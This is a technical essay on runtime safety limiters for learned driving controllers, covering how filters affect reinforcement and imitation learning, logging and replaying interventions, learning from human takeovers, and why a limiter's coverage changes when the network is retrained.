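With the 79 m limiter, every proposal of 79 m or less produces the same gap and the same score. The learner learns that 79 m is better than 95 m, but it has no data favouring 50 m over 60 m or 30 m. The car settles at 79 m, with a score of 71. With the 39 m limiter, the learner can find the best gap and score 100, even though the limiter still blocks the 30 m proposal.

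Premise 2 is therefore true of an over-tight limiter, and the loss is the gap between the best score inside the envelope and the best safe score. The loss is zero if the best safe behaviour is already inside the envelope. If the car can always stay within the tighter envelope, the rest of the proof still works, so the learner can still find the best policy that the limiter allows. It could learn to brake more smoothly, for example, or to react earlier to cars that are about to change lanes. Loosening the limit would raise the best score the learner can reach, provided that someone can show that the looser limit is safe.

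Real limiters often have some of this excess caution. According to Könighofer and colleagues, many designs avoid the undecidability problem by restricting the system more than safety requires. Their example is control barrier functions, mathematical expressions that define a safe region. One method requires these functions to be linear up to a constant, which makes them easy to compute but overly conservative.

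### Projection and the learning update

Some earlier findings appear to contradict the theorem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that a learner can end up with a worse policy than it could have had when a limiter replaces unsafe actions with the closest safe ones, an operation called projection. The minimum-gap limiter works this way, since firm braking is the allowed command closest to any milder one.

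Their first case is Q-learning, in which the algorithm estimates the long-run result $Q(s,a)$ of each action and picks the action with the best estimate. If the limiter has only executed safe actions, the estimates for unsafe ones are guesses. A bad guess may lead the algorithm to pick an unsafe action, and the limiter then executes the closest safe action, which need not be the best one. Suppose a driving policy that controls both steering and braking is approaching a slow lorry and proposes braking slightly too weakly. The closest safe action is to brake a little harder, although changing lanes might be much better.

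The remedy is to choose the best-rated action directly from the safe ones. Gros and colleagues prove that this gives the best safe policy if the estimates are right for safe actions. The limiter described earlier that removes unsafe options from a ranked list does the same.

They also examine policy-gradient methods, which shift the network's weights in the direction that should increase the return. An intervention complicates the calculation, because a small change in the proposal may have no effect on what the car does. For a policy that gives one definite action in each state, the correct direction is

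$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; M(s)\; \nabla_a A(s,a)\right]$$

where $J$ is the return, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the proposed action, and $A(s,a)$ measures how much better the executed action $a$ is than the policy's usual result from that state. The matrix $M(s)$ removes the changes that the limiter blocks. In the cruise controller, where the only action is an acceleration, $M$ is 1 when the limiter is idle and 0 when it overrides the network. An algorithm that leaves out $M$ generally gets a biased direction, because it treats blocked changes as if they had reached the brakes.

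The correction is simpler for policies that choose actions at random. The algorithm has to credit the outcome to the action the learner proposed, even though the limiter executed a different one.

Oh and colleagues cite this work as one source of the belief that filters harm learning, but the two results are compatible. In the filtered process, the learner always attributes the outcome to the action it proposed, and the filter is a fixed part of the environment. The bias arises when an algorithm mixes up proposed and executed actions. Gros and colleagues offer corrections for it and say that the size of the loss depends on the problem, but they did not measure the loss. Their one simulation, in which a two-dimensional system must stay inside a circle, illustrates the corrected method for random policies.

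The corrections don't stop different proposals from having the same result, as 60 m and 30 m did in the cruise example. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this problem "action aliasing" and compare its effects in two designs. In one, the filter is part of the environment, as in Oh and colleagues' design, so the learner has to find out from experience that a range of proposals has the same value. In the other, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and the algorithm calculates how the executed action changes with the proposed one. During an override of the cruise controller, that rate of change is zero, so the network's update for that state is also zero, however far its proposal is from an allowed one.

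Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same in both designs, so the choice affects only how learning proceeds. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable remedies that design matched or outperformed the other in a range of environments.

### Proposed actions, executed actions and penalties

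When the filter is part of the environment, the most common remedy is to penalize each intervention. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes this penalty and two choices about which action the algorithm stores as training data.

| Stored in the training data | What the learner can take from an intervention | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | What happens when the limiter overrides this proposal | All rejected proposals may look alike, so the learner may keep making them |
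| Executed action | What happens after the limiter's action | No information about the rejected proposal; unsuitable for algorithms that can only learn from their own choices |
| Proposed action, with a penalty in the reward | How far the proposal was from an allowed action | Too large a penalty makes the learner over-cautious |

The penalty that worked best for them is the squared difference between the proposed and the executed action, multiplied by a weight. Under the 79 m limiter, a 30 m proposal now scores worse than a 60 m one, so the learner has a signal again. That signal pushes the learner toward 79 m even though the best gap is 50 m, because a penalty can teach the network to respect a limiter but cannot show that the limiter is too tight.

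Staying within the limiter's bounds also prevents *chattering*, the oscillation that repeated overrides can cause. If a cruise network aimed for a 60 m gap and the limiter enforced a minimum of 79 m, the car would close in until the limiter braked firmly, drop back, and then speed up again, and passengers would feel every cycle.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this on a simulated Crazyflie, a small drone that had to fly a figure of eight in 5 s. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone could not track it perfectly without breaking a limit. The highest possible return was 250. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points. Standard training had no filter, and some versions included a fixed penalty for each step that broke a limit. Filtered training combined the filter, the correction penalty and safe starting states. The table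 gives mean returns, and higher values in its last column mean jerkier commands.

| Training | Return with the filter on | Return with the filter off | Rate of change of commands, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| Standard, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Standard, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 |
| Filtered, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
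| Filtered, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filtered, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filtered, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

Adding a filter to a policy trained without a filter or a penalty reduced its return by a tenth and produced the jerkiest flight, which is the harm that critics of limiters have in mind. But training with the filter raised the return from 200.2 to 214.1 and more than halved the jerkiness. Standard training with a small violation penalty achieved most of that gain in return, reaching 210.3. Individual results varied by about 14 points either way, so the difference between 210.3 and 214.1 is weak evidence that the filter itself improves the final policy.

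The filter had a clearer effect on training. Training with the filter and safe starting states reached 80% of its final return ten times faster than standard training without penalties, but each step took about five times as long to compute because the filter had to solve an optimisation problem. Limit violations during training fell from 82.8% of steps to 0.22%. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the limits slightly so that the filter could always find a solution.

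The column with the filter off shows why training and deployment need the same filter. With a correction weight of 1, the return fell from 214.1 to 31.2 when the researchers removed the filter, because the policy had learned to rely on it. A weight of 10 largely prevented this, although results without the filter varied a good deal and the drone still broke limits.

The table also shows how the limits themselves affected performance. The highest return of any version was 229.0, which a policy with a violation penalty of 0.01 achieved by breaking the limits with the filter off. The best result with the filter on was 6.5% lower. That difference is a real loss only if the limits were stricter than necessary, since the drone could never have reached 229.0 if they marked, for example, a wall.

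Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew a real drone five times with each of five controllers. Filtered training with a weight of 1 achieved a return of 316.1 out of a possible 375, compared with 263.5 for standard training without a penalty. Standard training with a violation penalty of 1 achieved 311.7 and gave smoother flight than any of the filtered versions. Both sets of results suggest that a policy does badly under a limiter that was absent from its training, and that it can learn about the limits in more than one way.

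### Safety cages in simulated driving

The evidence from driving is more limited but supports the same conclusion. In a 2021 study of car-following on a simulated motorway, Kuutti and colleagues used the headway and time-to-collision cages during reinforcement learning and penalised the learner for each breach. They report that this consistently made exploration safer, sped up learning and improved the final models.

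In tests with the cages switched off, which covered ordinary traffic and scenarios designed to cause crashes, the models that had trained with cages drove more safely than those that had not. A small network that could not learn to drive by reinforcement learning alone learned to drive without collisions when the cages were on during training. The drone, by contrast, failed when it lost its filter. The penalty for breaches may explain the difference, since the drone policies that depended most on the filter had the smallest penalties.

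These cages leave the learner plenty of room. At 30 m/s, they require no braking at gaps over 48 m unless the car is closing quickly on the one ahead. With a 79 m limiter, the same experiment might well have produced a safe network that kept needlessly long gaps.

### Driving models that learn by imitation

Kuutti and colleagues also say that imitation is often the preferred way to train driving networks. The network learns to reproduce a competent driver's recorded commands. It does not try out actions and has no reward to maximise, so a limiter cannot deprive it of exploration. Premise 2 therefore hardly applies to this form of training.

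The argument about the performance ceiling also applies here, because it depends on the limiter, not the learning method. A perfect limiter passes every safe command unchanged, so it has no effect on a network that has learned to follow safely at 60 m. An overly strict limiter would make the same network follow at 79 m.

An earlier experiment supports the first half of this. In *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues trained two networks on two hours of simulated driving by a rule-based driver that aimed for a 2 s headway, or 60 m at 30 m/s. The deep network had three hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the shallow one had a single layer of 10. All the training data came from dry roads without emergency braking, but the tests included slippery roads and a car ahead that braked hard about once an hour.

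| Network | Crashes in 10 hours | Cage interventions | Shortest headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, with cages | 0 | 0 | 1.74 s |
| Shallow, without cages | 6 | – | 0 s |
| Shallow, with cages | 0 | 360 | 0.78 s |
| Shallow, retrained, with cages | 0 | 198 | 1.15 s |

The cages never overrode the deep network, so they did not lower its performance. The shallow network handled ordinary traffic, including on slippery roads, but in emergencies it began to slow down and then accelerated into the car ahead. The cages prevented all six crashes by overriding 360 commands over a total of 14.4 s.

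The researchers then added the interventions to the training data, with the cages' braking as the correct answer, and trained the shallow network further. Interventions fell by 45%. This is the executed-action method from the comparison above, with the limiter in place of the expert driver. The researchers tested each network only once, for ten hours with roughly ten emergencies, so part of the drop could be due to chance. They also did not test the retrained network without cages, so it is unknown whether it would still have crashed.

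The finding about chattering is, if anything, more relevant to imitation learning than to reinforcement learning. A network trained to copy drivers who follow at 60 m cannot learn from their data that its own car has a limiter set to 79 m. The car will keep closing in, and the limiter will keep braking, until developers add examples of the interventions to the training data.

Those examples are good to learn from when the limiter braked because the network was about to cause a collision. But if the limiter brakes at 60 m only because its constants are wrong, a network that copies it will learn to keep a 79 m gap by itself. Interventions would then become rare, but the car would still follow at a needlessly long distance.

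## Logged out-of-envelope events as training data

An intervention removes one outcome that the learned function would have learned from (premise 3), but it also marks a moment when the network and the limiter disagreed, which the car can record. In the main proposal for combining a limiter with learning, the car logs out-of-envelope events, both limit breaches and novel situations, and developers use the recordings for offline retraining. They release the new version through a *controlled update*, a change to deployed software that first has to pass defined tests, review and any required approval.

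### What an intervention log contains

Suppose the cruise network proposes to hold its speed of 30 m/s at a gap of 60 m, and a limiter with a 79 m minimum brakes instead. A complete log entry has four parts:

| Part | Example | What developers can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Camera and radar recordings, both cars at 30 m/s, gap 60 m | The situation in which the network and the limiter disagreed |
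| Proposed command | Hold speed | What the network would have done |
| Executed command | Brake at 4 m/s² | What the car did |
| Reason | Gap below 79 m | Which rule the proposal broke |

The outcome of holding speed is missing, but developers have the full scene and can try to estimate it.

Missing entries are a more serious problem. If the limiter fails to detect a hazard, it does not intervene, so a car that records only interventions has no record of that hazard. The log therefore shows the number of interventions but not the share of hazards that the limiter caught. Estimating that share requires paired runs with and without the limiter.

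### A log that is 4% real

In a hypothetical example, a fleet with the cruise controller drives 10 million km. A real hazard, meaning that the network's command would cause a crash, occurs once per 100,000 km. The limiter catches 80% of these hazards. It also intervenes falsely once per 5,000 km, for example because its radar misclassifies a sign gantry as a stationary car.

| Event | Number | In the log |
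|---|---|---|
| Real hazard, caught | 80 | Yes |
| False intervention | 2,000 | Yes |
| Real hazard, missed | 20 | No |

The log has 2,080 entries, of which 3.8% are real. In general, if $h$ is the number of hazards per kilometre, $c$ the share that the limiter catches and $f$ the number of false interventions per kilometre, the real share of the log is

$$\frac{c\,h}{c\,h + f} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.00001}{0.8 \times 0.00001 + 0.0002} \approx 0.038$$

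If the limiter caught every hazard, the share of logged interventions that responded to real hazards would rise only to 4.8%. Cutting false interventions by 90% would raise it to 29%. Because real hazards are so rare, the quality of the log depends mostly on how often the limiter intervenes when there is no hazard.

If the developers label all 2,080 entries "brake here" and retrain the network on them alone, it can fit the data perfectly by always braking. The log contains no example of a car that should have kept going.

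Adding ordinary driving data helps but does not correct the wrong labels. When a network trains to minimise squared error, its output for situations it cannot distinguish tends towards the average of their labels. The cruise network receives no information about gantries, so it cannot distinguish a false intervention under a gantry from normal driving 100 m behind another car. If the training data contain 2,000 such interventions labelled −4 m/s² and 18,000 similar moments labelled 0, the network learns to brake at 0.4 m/s² in all of them. Over ten seconds, the car would lose 4 m/s for no reason.

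The network may still learn something useful from the 80 real entries, such as braking when the vehicle closes quickly on a slow lorry. The 20 missed hazards have no effect on the training.

### The dependability cage

The most developed design for logging events and returning them to developers is the dependability cage from Clausthal University of Technology. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain et al., 2024) summarises the development cycle the Clausthal group proposed in 2018. Engineers build the cage alongside the driving system and test it in simulation or a restricted laboratory. Developers then use the cage's recordings from operation in the next round of development.

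The April 2026 version, described in *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026), applies this cycle to perception. Several different networks process the sensor data in parallel, and each produces a list of objects with their classes, positions and orientations.

The *function monitor*, formerly the qualitative monitor, compares these lists. It calculates a safe zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size, and ignores everything outside the zone. If two networks disagree about an object inside the zone by more than a threshold taken from the hazard analysis, the monitor raises a flag. A voting component then excludes the network that deviates from the majority, and the system combines the remaining lists.

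If the *anomaly monitor* (formerly the quantitative monitor) finds something unfamiliar in the scene, the car is designed to switch to a fallback that uses no machine learning. The fallback groups nearby points from the LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, and fits simple shapes to them, such as a rectangle for a vehicle and a cylinder for a pedestrian. With this cruder picture of its surroundings, the car can drive on under restrictions or come to a controlled stop.

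A flag from either monitor also starts a recording. For a disagreement, the recording includes the raw sensor data and the conflicting object lists. For an anomaly, it includes the sensor data and the perception results. Developers add these recordings to the training data and retrain the perception networks.

In the 2023 version of the function monitor, a flag could mean an obstacle in the braking zone, which is close to a limit breach. In the 2026 version, it means that two networks disagree, so at least one of them is probably wrong. These disagreements are useful for choosing training data. However, the 2024 algorithm treats two empty object lists as consistent, so if both networks overlook a pedestrian, the cage raises no flag and records nothing.

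### Testing the cage

Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, report that the function monitor had already worked on an industrial prototype of a motorway pilot, with data from German roads. Their own experiments test the anomaly monitor on images of handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on seven of the ten digits. A poor reconstruction should indicate that an image is unfamiliar.

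The basic method missed 83% of the digits the autoencoder had never trained on. A redesigned network reduced this to 8%. The final version also ran a digit classifier on the original image and the reconstruction, and flagged the image if the two results differed. It missed no unknown digits, but its false alarms on familiar digits rose from 8% to 20%. Each figure comes from 100 images.

Rausch and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less for safety than missed novelties. But false alarms also clutter a training log with useless recordings. If cars pass one scene per kilometre and the monitor wrongly flags one familiar scene in a thousand, the hypothetical fleet logs 10,000 of them.

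Detecting anomalies proved much harder in real road images. Habib, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes*, tested GANomaly, a related method in which one network reconstructs images and another learns to distinguish the reconstructions from real ones. They trained it on 6,239 street scenes without motorcycles, bicycles, riders or trains, then tested it on 957 images that contained at least one of these and 902 that contained none. One way of scoring the images gave results close to chance, and another flagged only three of the 957 novel images. GANomaly had learned to reconstruct motorcycles just as well as everything else, and some of the labelled objects were barely visible.

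Habib and colleagues also reached 96.3% accuracy, but only by using the novel images to set the threshold and scaling the two groups' scores separately. A car on the road cannot do this, because it does not know in advance which scenes are novel. Habib and colleagues conclude that the method failed on these scenes. If a motorcycle cut in front of a car with this monitor, the monitor would probably not log it as a novel situation.

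Aniculaesei and colleagues tested the function monitor on a full-size delivery vehicle. They drove it towards a static obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h and adjusted the safe zone until the vehicle always stopped at least 1 m short. They also had to filter out stray LiDAR points, which would otherwise have caused false stops. With the filter, the vehicle completed several laps of the test track without one.

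The design by Aniculaesei and colleagues includes a remote operator, and only a human can release the vehicle after an emergency stop. In one planned scenario, the vehicle stops at a narrow section of road, and the operator lets it continue slowly with a smaller safe zone. The operator's decision could help developers sort the log, since a person has already judged whether the way is clear, but the researchers do not use it this way.

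The 2024 tests covered three scenes, using a stationary model car in a laboratory. A wooden pedestrian that only one of the two sensors could detect triggered a flag inside the safe zone but not outside it. A traffic light that both sensors detected triggered no flag. The results matched expectations, but three scenes are too few to estimate the rate of false or missed flags.

For the 2026 version, Aslam and colleagues fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with cameras and LiDAR and staged two scenes in a car park. In one, they placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera network classified the picture as a truck, while the LiDAR network found no vehicle. The function monitor detected the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. Two networks that disagree have no majority, so the test could not show whether voting picks the right network.

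In the other scene, a person lay on the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, the car stopped and the system recorded the event. After the team retrained the perception network on the recording and repeated the scene, the network recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the cage did not raise a flag or make an emergency stop.

Of these five papers on the cage, only the 2026 one retrains on a recorded event and compares the retrained network with the original. The comparison shows that the cycle can work from end to end, but it covers a single scene and gives no figures. Aslam and colleagues do not report whether the retrained network recognises people lying elsewhere or in other positions, whether it became worse at anything else, or how the car's planner responded to the pedestrian once the emergency stop was gone. They tested the two monitors separately and have not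 yet validated the switch to the fallback. They plan a quantitative evaluation on public roads.

### Triggers and uploads

An event can become a training example only if the car records it, which requires a *trigger*, a condition that makes the car save a recording. Cars need triggers because they produce too much data to keep all of it. Aslam and colleagues put their project's sensor output at about 33.3 GB per kilometre. At that rate, the invented fleet would generate 333 million GB over its 10 million km. One-minute recordings of the 2,080 interventions, made at 30 m/s, would come to about 125,000 GB, less than 0.04% of the total.

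If a vehicle saves data only when the limiter intervenes, it will record none of the 20 missed hazards. Saving random samples of ordinary driving would add little, since a 1% sample has only about a one-in-five chance of including any of them. Developers need triggers that do not depend on the limiter, such as a collision or a driver taking control.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger of this kind in production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Whenever a driver or safety tester takes over, the vehicle saves the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after, including sensor data, the driving model's planned paths and the person's correction. One corresponding author has an address at Changan, a Chinese carmaker.

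Many takeovers have little to do with hazards. In the raw logs, 35.8% of takeovers concerned navigation, such as missing a right turn, 33.5% concerned lane changes, and 22.3% concerned obstacle avoidance. The rest involved braking, traffic signals and other issues. A takeover log therefore includes mistakes that would not trigger any safety limit, but it needs sorting as much as an intervention log does.

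Triggers can also be more specific. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, a study with co-authors from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, used three in a simulator. A rule-based expert driver ran in the background and took over in any of these cases:

- the expert wanted to slow down behind another car and the driving model failed to respond for 0.5 s;
- the car would hit something within 1 s at constant velocity;
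- the car was stuck in dense traffic because it kept missing chances to change lanes.

The expert had access to the complete state of the simulated world, which no driver or limiter has on a real road.

Developers can also find events by running a new model alongside the active one, a method often called shadow mode. Both models receive the same sensor data, but only the active one controls the car. The car saves a recording when their outputs differ. This can reveal a hazard that the limiter missed, such as a motorcycle that the new model would brake for and the active one would not. However, models trained on similar data may miss the same hazards.

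Aslam and colleagues write that Tesla announced a shadow mode in 2016, after a fatal crash in which its Autopilot failed to detect a white lorry against a bright sky. They describe early work on the dependability cage as extending this idea, because the cage also checks whether the active function is behaving correctly and is in a known environment.

Shadow mode has the same gap as an intervention log, because the new model's commands never reach the brakes and nobody observes what they would have led to. None of these papers documents how robotaxi companies set their triggers or how carmakers use shadow mode today. That information would have to come from the companies' own engineering accounts.

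### Sorting interventions with counterfactual replay

The next step is to separate the 80 real entries from the 2,000 false ones. At ten minutes per entry, one person could review the whole log in about 350 hours. For a fleet that drives a thousand times as far, developers would need to automate most of this work.

*Counterfactual replay* means re-running a logged event in simulation to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. In the cruise example, the simulator starts from the recorded 60 m gap with both cars at 30 m/s, and the rear car holds its speed, as the network proposed. If the car ahead brakes, the rear car responds after half a second.

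| Car ahead in the replay | Follower's brakes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its speed, as recorded | Any | Gap stays at 60 m |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | Crash, since the follower would need a gap of 71 m |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | Follower stops 26 m behind |

The limiter protects against the rare case in which the driver ahead brakes hard. If developers only replayed the recorded traffic, they would class almost every intervention of this kind as false. They therefore need to vary the behaviour of the car ahead and decide which variations are reasonable.

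The result also depends on the simulated brakes. If the limiter assumes weaker brakes than the car has, and the simulator uses the same wrong figure, the limiter's mistake will look correct in the replay.

Replaying other road users' recorded movements adds another error. Suppose the limiter's braking opened a gap and another driver merged into it. In a replay where the car holds its speed, the gap never opens, but the recorded driver still merges. The simulator reports a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided by staying in their lane. A realistic replay has to simulate how people react, which is harder than repeating what they did.

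Both takeover studies simplify this problem by replaying other traffic as recorded. Gao and colleagues simulate only two seconds at a time, which limits how far the replay can drift from what other drivers would have done but also leaves out any later consequences.

A replay for the cruise network has to recalculate only three numbers, but most driving models use camera images. If the simulated car leaves its recorded path, the simulator has to produce images from positions where there was no camera. Ren and colleagues do this with 4D Gaussian splatting, which builds a moving three-dimensional scene from recordings and renders it from new viewpoints. Their simulator also produces matching LiDAR data.

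Ren and colleagues use replay to test a retrained model, and Gao and colleagues use it for training. Neither team uses it to decide whether an intervention was necessary, so the evidence for replay as a labelling method is indirect. Still, premise 3 is too strong, because developers can use replay to estimate the outcome that an intervention prevented. The estimate's accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated brakes and traffic are, and developers can't replay a hazard that wasn't recorded.

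### Choosing the right label

Once developers know which interventions were justified, they have to label each one with the output the network should have produced. For a perception network, the label describes the scene, so the person on the road in the Clausthal test needed the label "pedestrian" whatever the car did next. For a driving policy, the label is an action or a path.

The limiter's own braking is often a poor label, even when the hazard was real. A permissive limiter brakes as late as it safely can, and therefore hard. Suppose a car doing 30 m/s approaches a lorry doing 20 m/s, and the limiter brakes at 6 m/s². The car needs 8.3 m of closing distance to match the lorry's speed. Starting two seconds earlier would have given it another 20 m, so braking at about 1.8 m/s² would have been enough. A network that copies the limiter learns to brake late and hard. Gentle braking two seconds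 earlier would be a better example, but the recording doesn't contain it.

False interventions need the opposite correction. In the gantry case, the correct label is to hold speed, which the network had already output. Training on the entry with that label changes the network little but does no harm.

Gao and colleagues used the moments before a takeover as training data without knowing the right action. Their driving model describes its next action in words before it plans a path. For the second before each takeover, they trained only this description, using warnings that fitted the cause, such as an instruction to stop and avoid a collision. This raised the average time to collision in the test drives from 7.53 to 7.99 s, which means the model kept somewhat larger margins.

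### Mixing with ordinary driving

Even with correct labels, a network trained only on logged events is prone to forgetting what it learned earlier, and it may brake too often because braking is common in the new data. Mixing in examples from the original training set guards against both problems.

Gao and colleagues tested what share of the training examples should come from takeovers. After one round of collecting takeovers, they trained versions of the model with shares from 10% to 100% and ran them on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes. Its driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions. The original model scored 84.79 and completed 64.84% of the routes in time and without a violation. The version trained with 20% takeover data scored 87.25 and completed 68.35%. Larger shares gave progressively worse results, and training on takeovers alone gave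 the worst.

The best share will differ for other models and data, but the pattern supports using events as a supplement. The driving score reached 89.72 after further training in replayed scenes and three rounds of data collection. The gains shrank from round to round. Gao and colleagues suggest this was because the expert had information that the model's front camera could not provide. A limiter with its own radar could cause the same problem, since a network cannot learn to brake for something absent from its inputs.

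### Learning from human takeovers

Kuutti and colleagues retrained a simulated car on its limiter's interventions, but the closest experiment with data from real cars uses human takeovers. In both cases, something outside the learned function rejects its behaviour and supplies another action. A person can also respond to hazards that no rule covers. But people sometimes take over when the model's plan was fine, and they often start necessary corrections late.

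Ren and colleagues developed a four-step method for such imperfect data. Their driving model uses seven cameras and LiDAR. Ten times a second, it proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds and follows the one it rates highest. After removing faulty recordings, they had recordings of 11,162 takeovers, totaling about 186 hours of driving.

1. *Generate alternatives.* For each moment, they collect the model's 32 paths, three randomly altered copies of each, the path that the car actually drove and five versions of it with an earlier correction.
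2. *Train a scorer.* A separate network learns to rate these paths. It generally learns to prefer the path closest to what the car did. In the six seconds before a takeover, it also learns to rate the recorded path below the alternatives, because that path led to the takeover.
3. *Replace some targets.* If an alternative in those six seconds scores clearly higher than the recorded path, it becomes the new training target. Everywhere else the recording stays.
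4. *Retrain the driving model.* Only the parts that propose and select paths change. The scorer stays with the developers, so the car needs no extra computing power.

The earlier corrections in step 1 come from a simple shift in time:

$$\tau_{t,j} = \left\{\, p_t(k\delta + \Delta_j) - p_t(\Delta_j) \,\right\}_{k=1}^{60}$$

Here $p_t(s)$ is the car's recorded position $s$ seconds after the moment $t$, $\delta$ is 0.1 s, and $\Delta_j$ is the shift, from 0.5 to 2.5 s. The formula takes the path the car drove starting $\Delta_j$ seconds after $t$ and moves its start to the car's position at $t$. If the driver began to steer away three seconds after $t$, a two-second shift produces a path that steers away after one second. The method discards shifted paths whose starting speed or direction differs too much from the car's at $t$. Some remaining paths leave the road, which is one reason the method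 needs the scorer.

The extra rule in step 2 adds the following penalty before a takeover:

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\,s(\tau^*) - \tilde{s}}\right)$$

where $s(\tau^*)$ is the score of the recorded path and $\tilde{s}$ is a kind of average score for the alternatives. The penalty shrinks as the recorded path falls below this average. It does not require anyone to say which alternative was right, and this suits takeover data, since the car never drove the alternatives.

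The team tested the retrained model in 587 scenes reconstructed from takeovers that were not in its training data. A run succeeded if it passed automatic checks, including checks for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs. The table gives success rates in percent. Direct imitation means training on the recorded paths unchanged, and a bypass is a manoeuvre around an obstacle when there is oncoming traffic.

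| Scene | Original model | Direct imitation | Corrected targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 86.94 | 84.90 | 92.65 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.40 | 78.95 | 82.46 |
| Bypass | 40.82 | 38.78 | 51.02 |
| Junction | 67.72 | 74.07 | 77.25 |
| Unprotected left turn | 42.55 | 63.83 | 72.34 |
| All scenes | 70.87 | 75.30 | 81.60 |

Direct imitation helped overall but made the model slightly worse at cut-ins (by about five scenes out of 245) and bypasses (by about one out of 49). Correcting the targets produced a larger gain, from 416 successful scenes to 479, and improved every category. In one example, when a pedestrian entered the car's path, the original model braked at about 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian, while the retrained model braked earlier, reached about 3.8 m/s² and nearly stopped.

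Further tests suggest that it helps to be selective about which labels to replace. The full method replaced about a third of the labels before takeovers and succeeded in 81.39% of a slightly different set of scenes. A version without the six-second window and the required margin replaced 78% and succeeded in 79.36%. The range of earlier corrections had a larger effect. With a single shift of 0.5 s instead of all five, success fell from 81.48% to 75.25%, about the same as direct imitation.

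This is good evidence that developers can learn from overridden driving without knowing what would have happened otherwise, but weaker evidence of safer driving. The surrounding traffic in the simulator only replayed the recording, and Ren and colleagues did not test the retrained model on the road. All the test scenes also came from takeovers, so a model that had become too cautious could pass the collision checks and still brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

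## How retraining changes the limiter's effectiveness

Suppose developers retrain the cruise network on logged events and leave the limiter unchanged. Even if the new version crashes less often than the old one in tests without the limiter, the car may not be safer with the limiter on, because the share of crashes that a limiter prevents depends on which mistakes the network makes. People who think limiters prevent learning and people who defend them would probably both take the test results to mean that the car has become safer.

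### Coverage

*Coverage* is the limiter's success rate: of the crashes that the learned function would cause alone, the share that the limiter prevents. If $r$ is the function's own crash rate per kilometre and $c$ is the coverage, the car with its limiter crashes at the rate

$$r_{\text{car}} = r\,(1-c)$$

The formula leaves out crashes that the limiter causes, for example by braking hard in front of a vehicle that is following closely. In the invented fleet, the network alone would cause 100 crashes in 10 million km. With 80% coverage, 20 of them still happen.

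*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) describes an attractive but illusory way to estimate the crash rate of the complete car. Developers would measure the limiter's coverage once in simulation, measure the crash rate of each new network without the limiter, and multiply. This assumes that coverage is a fixed property of the limiter. If it were, the method would take much less testing than measuring the complete car's very low crash rate directly, and the argument would still hold after frequent retraining.

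### Why coverage depends on the network

Suppose the fleet's 100 hazards are of two kinds. In 80 of them, the network reacts too late to a slow lorry, which the limiter's radar detects well, and the limiter prevents 95% of the crashes. In the other 20, a motorcycle cuts in, and the limiter prevents only 20% of the crashes. The table compares the old network with two possible results of retraining.

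| Network | Lorry hazards | Motorcycle hazards | Own crashes | Coverage | Crashes with limiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| New, motorcycles unchanged | 10 | 20 | 30 | 45% | 16.5 |
| New, motorcycles worse | 10 | 30 | 40 | 39% | 24.5 |

Coverage falls sharply in both cases, but the car still becomes safer in the first. In the second, the network alone would crash 60% less often than before, but the car with its limiter crashes more often. This is because retraining mainly removes lorry hazards that the limiter would have caught anyway, and adds motorcycle hazards that it mostly misses.

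*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) argues that, for any program with a separate checker, the checker's coverage can be defined only for a particular program or a range of possible programs. A change to the program is guaranteed in advance not to make the whole system worse only if it corrects some failures and adds no new ones. Developers can rarely promise that retraining a neural network will add no new failures, because it adjusts weights that affect many situations at once.

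Popov and Strigini also identify a less obvious mistake. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that the function fails in situation $x$, and $C(x)$ the probability that the limiter catches that failure. For a situation $X$ drawn at random from ordinary driving, the probability of a failure that the limiter misses is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]\,\bigl(1-\mathbb{E}[C(X)]\bigr) - \operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\theta(X),\,C(X)\bigr)$$

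A developer who tests the limiter in each kind of situation and averages the results, weighted by how common each situation is, gets $\mathbb{E[C(X)]}$, which omits the covariance. If motorcycles cutting in make up 1% of the fleet's encounters and slow lorries the other 99%, the average coverage is about 94%. At that coverage the developer would expect 6 crashes with the old network, but it has 20. The estimate is too optimistic because the network fails most often where the limiter is weakest. With a different network, the estimate could be too pessimistic.

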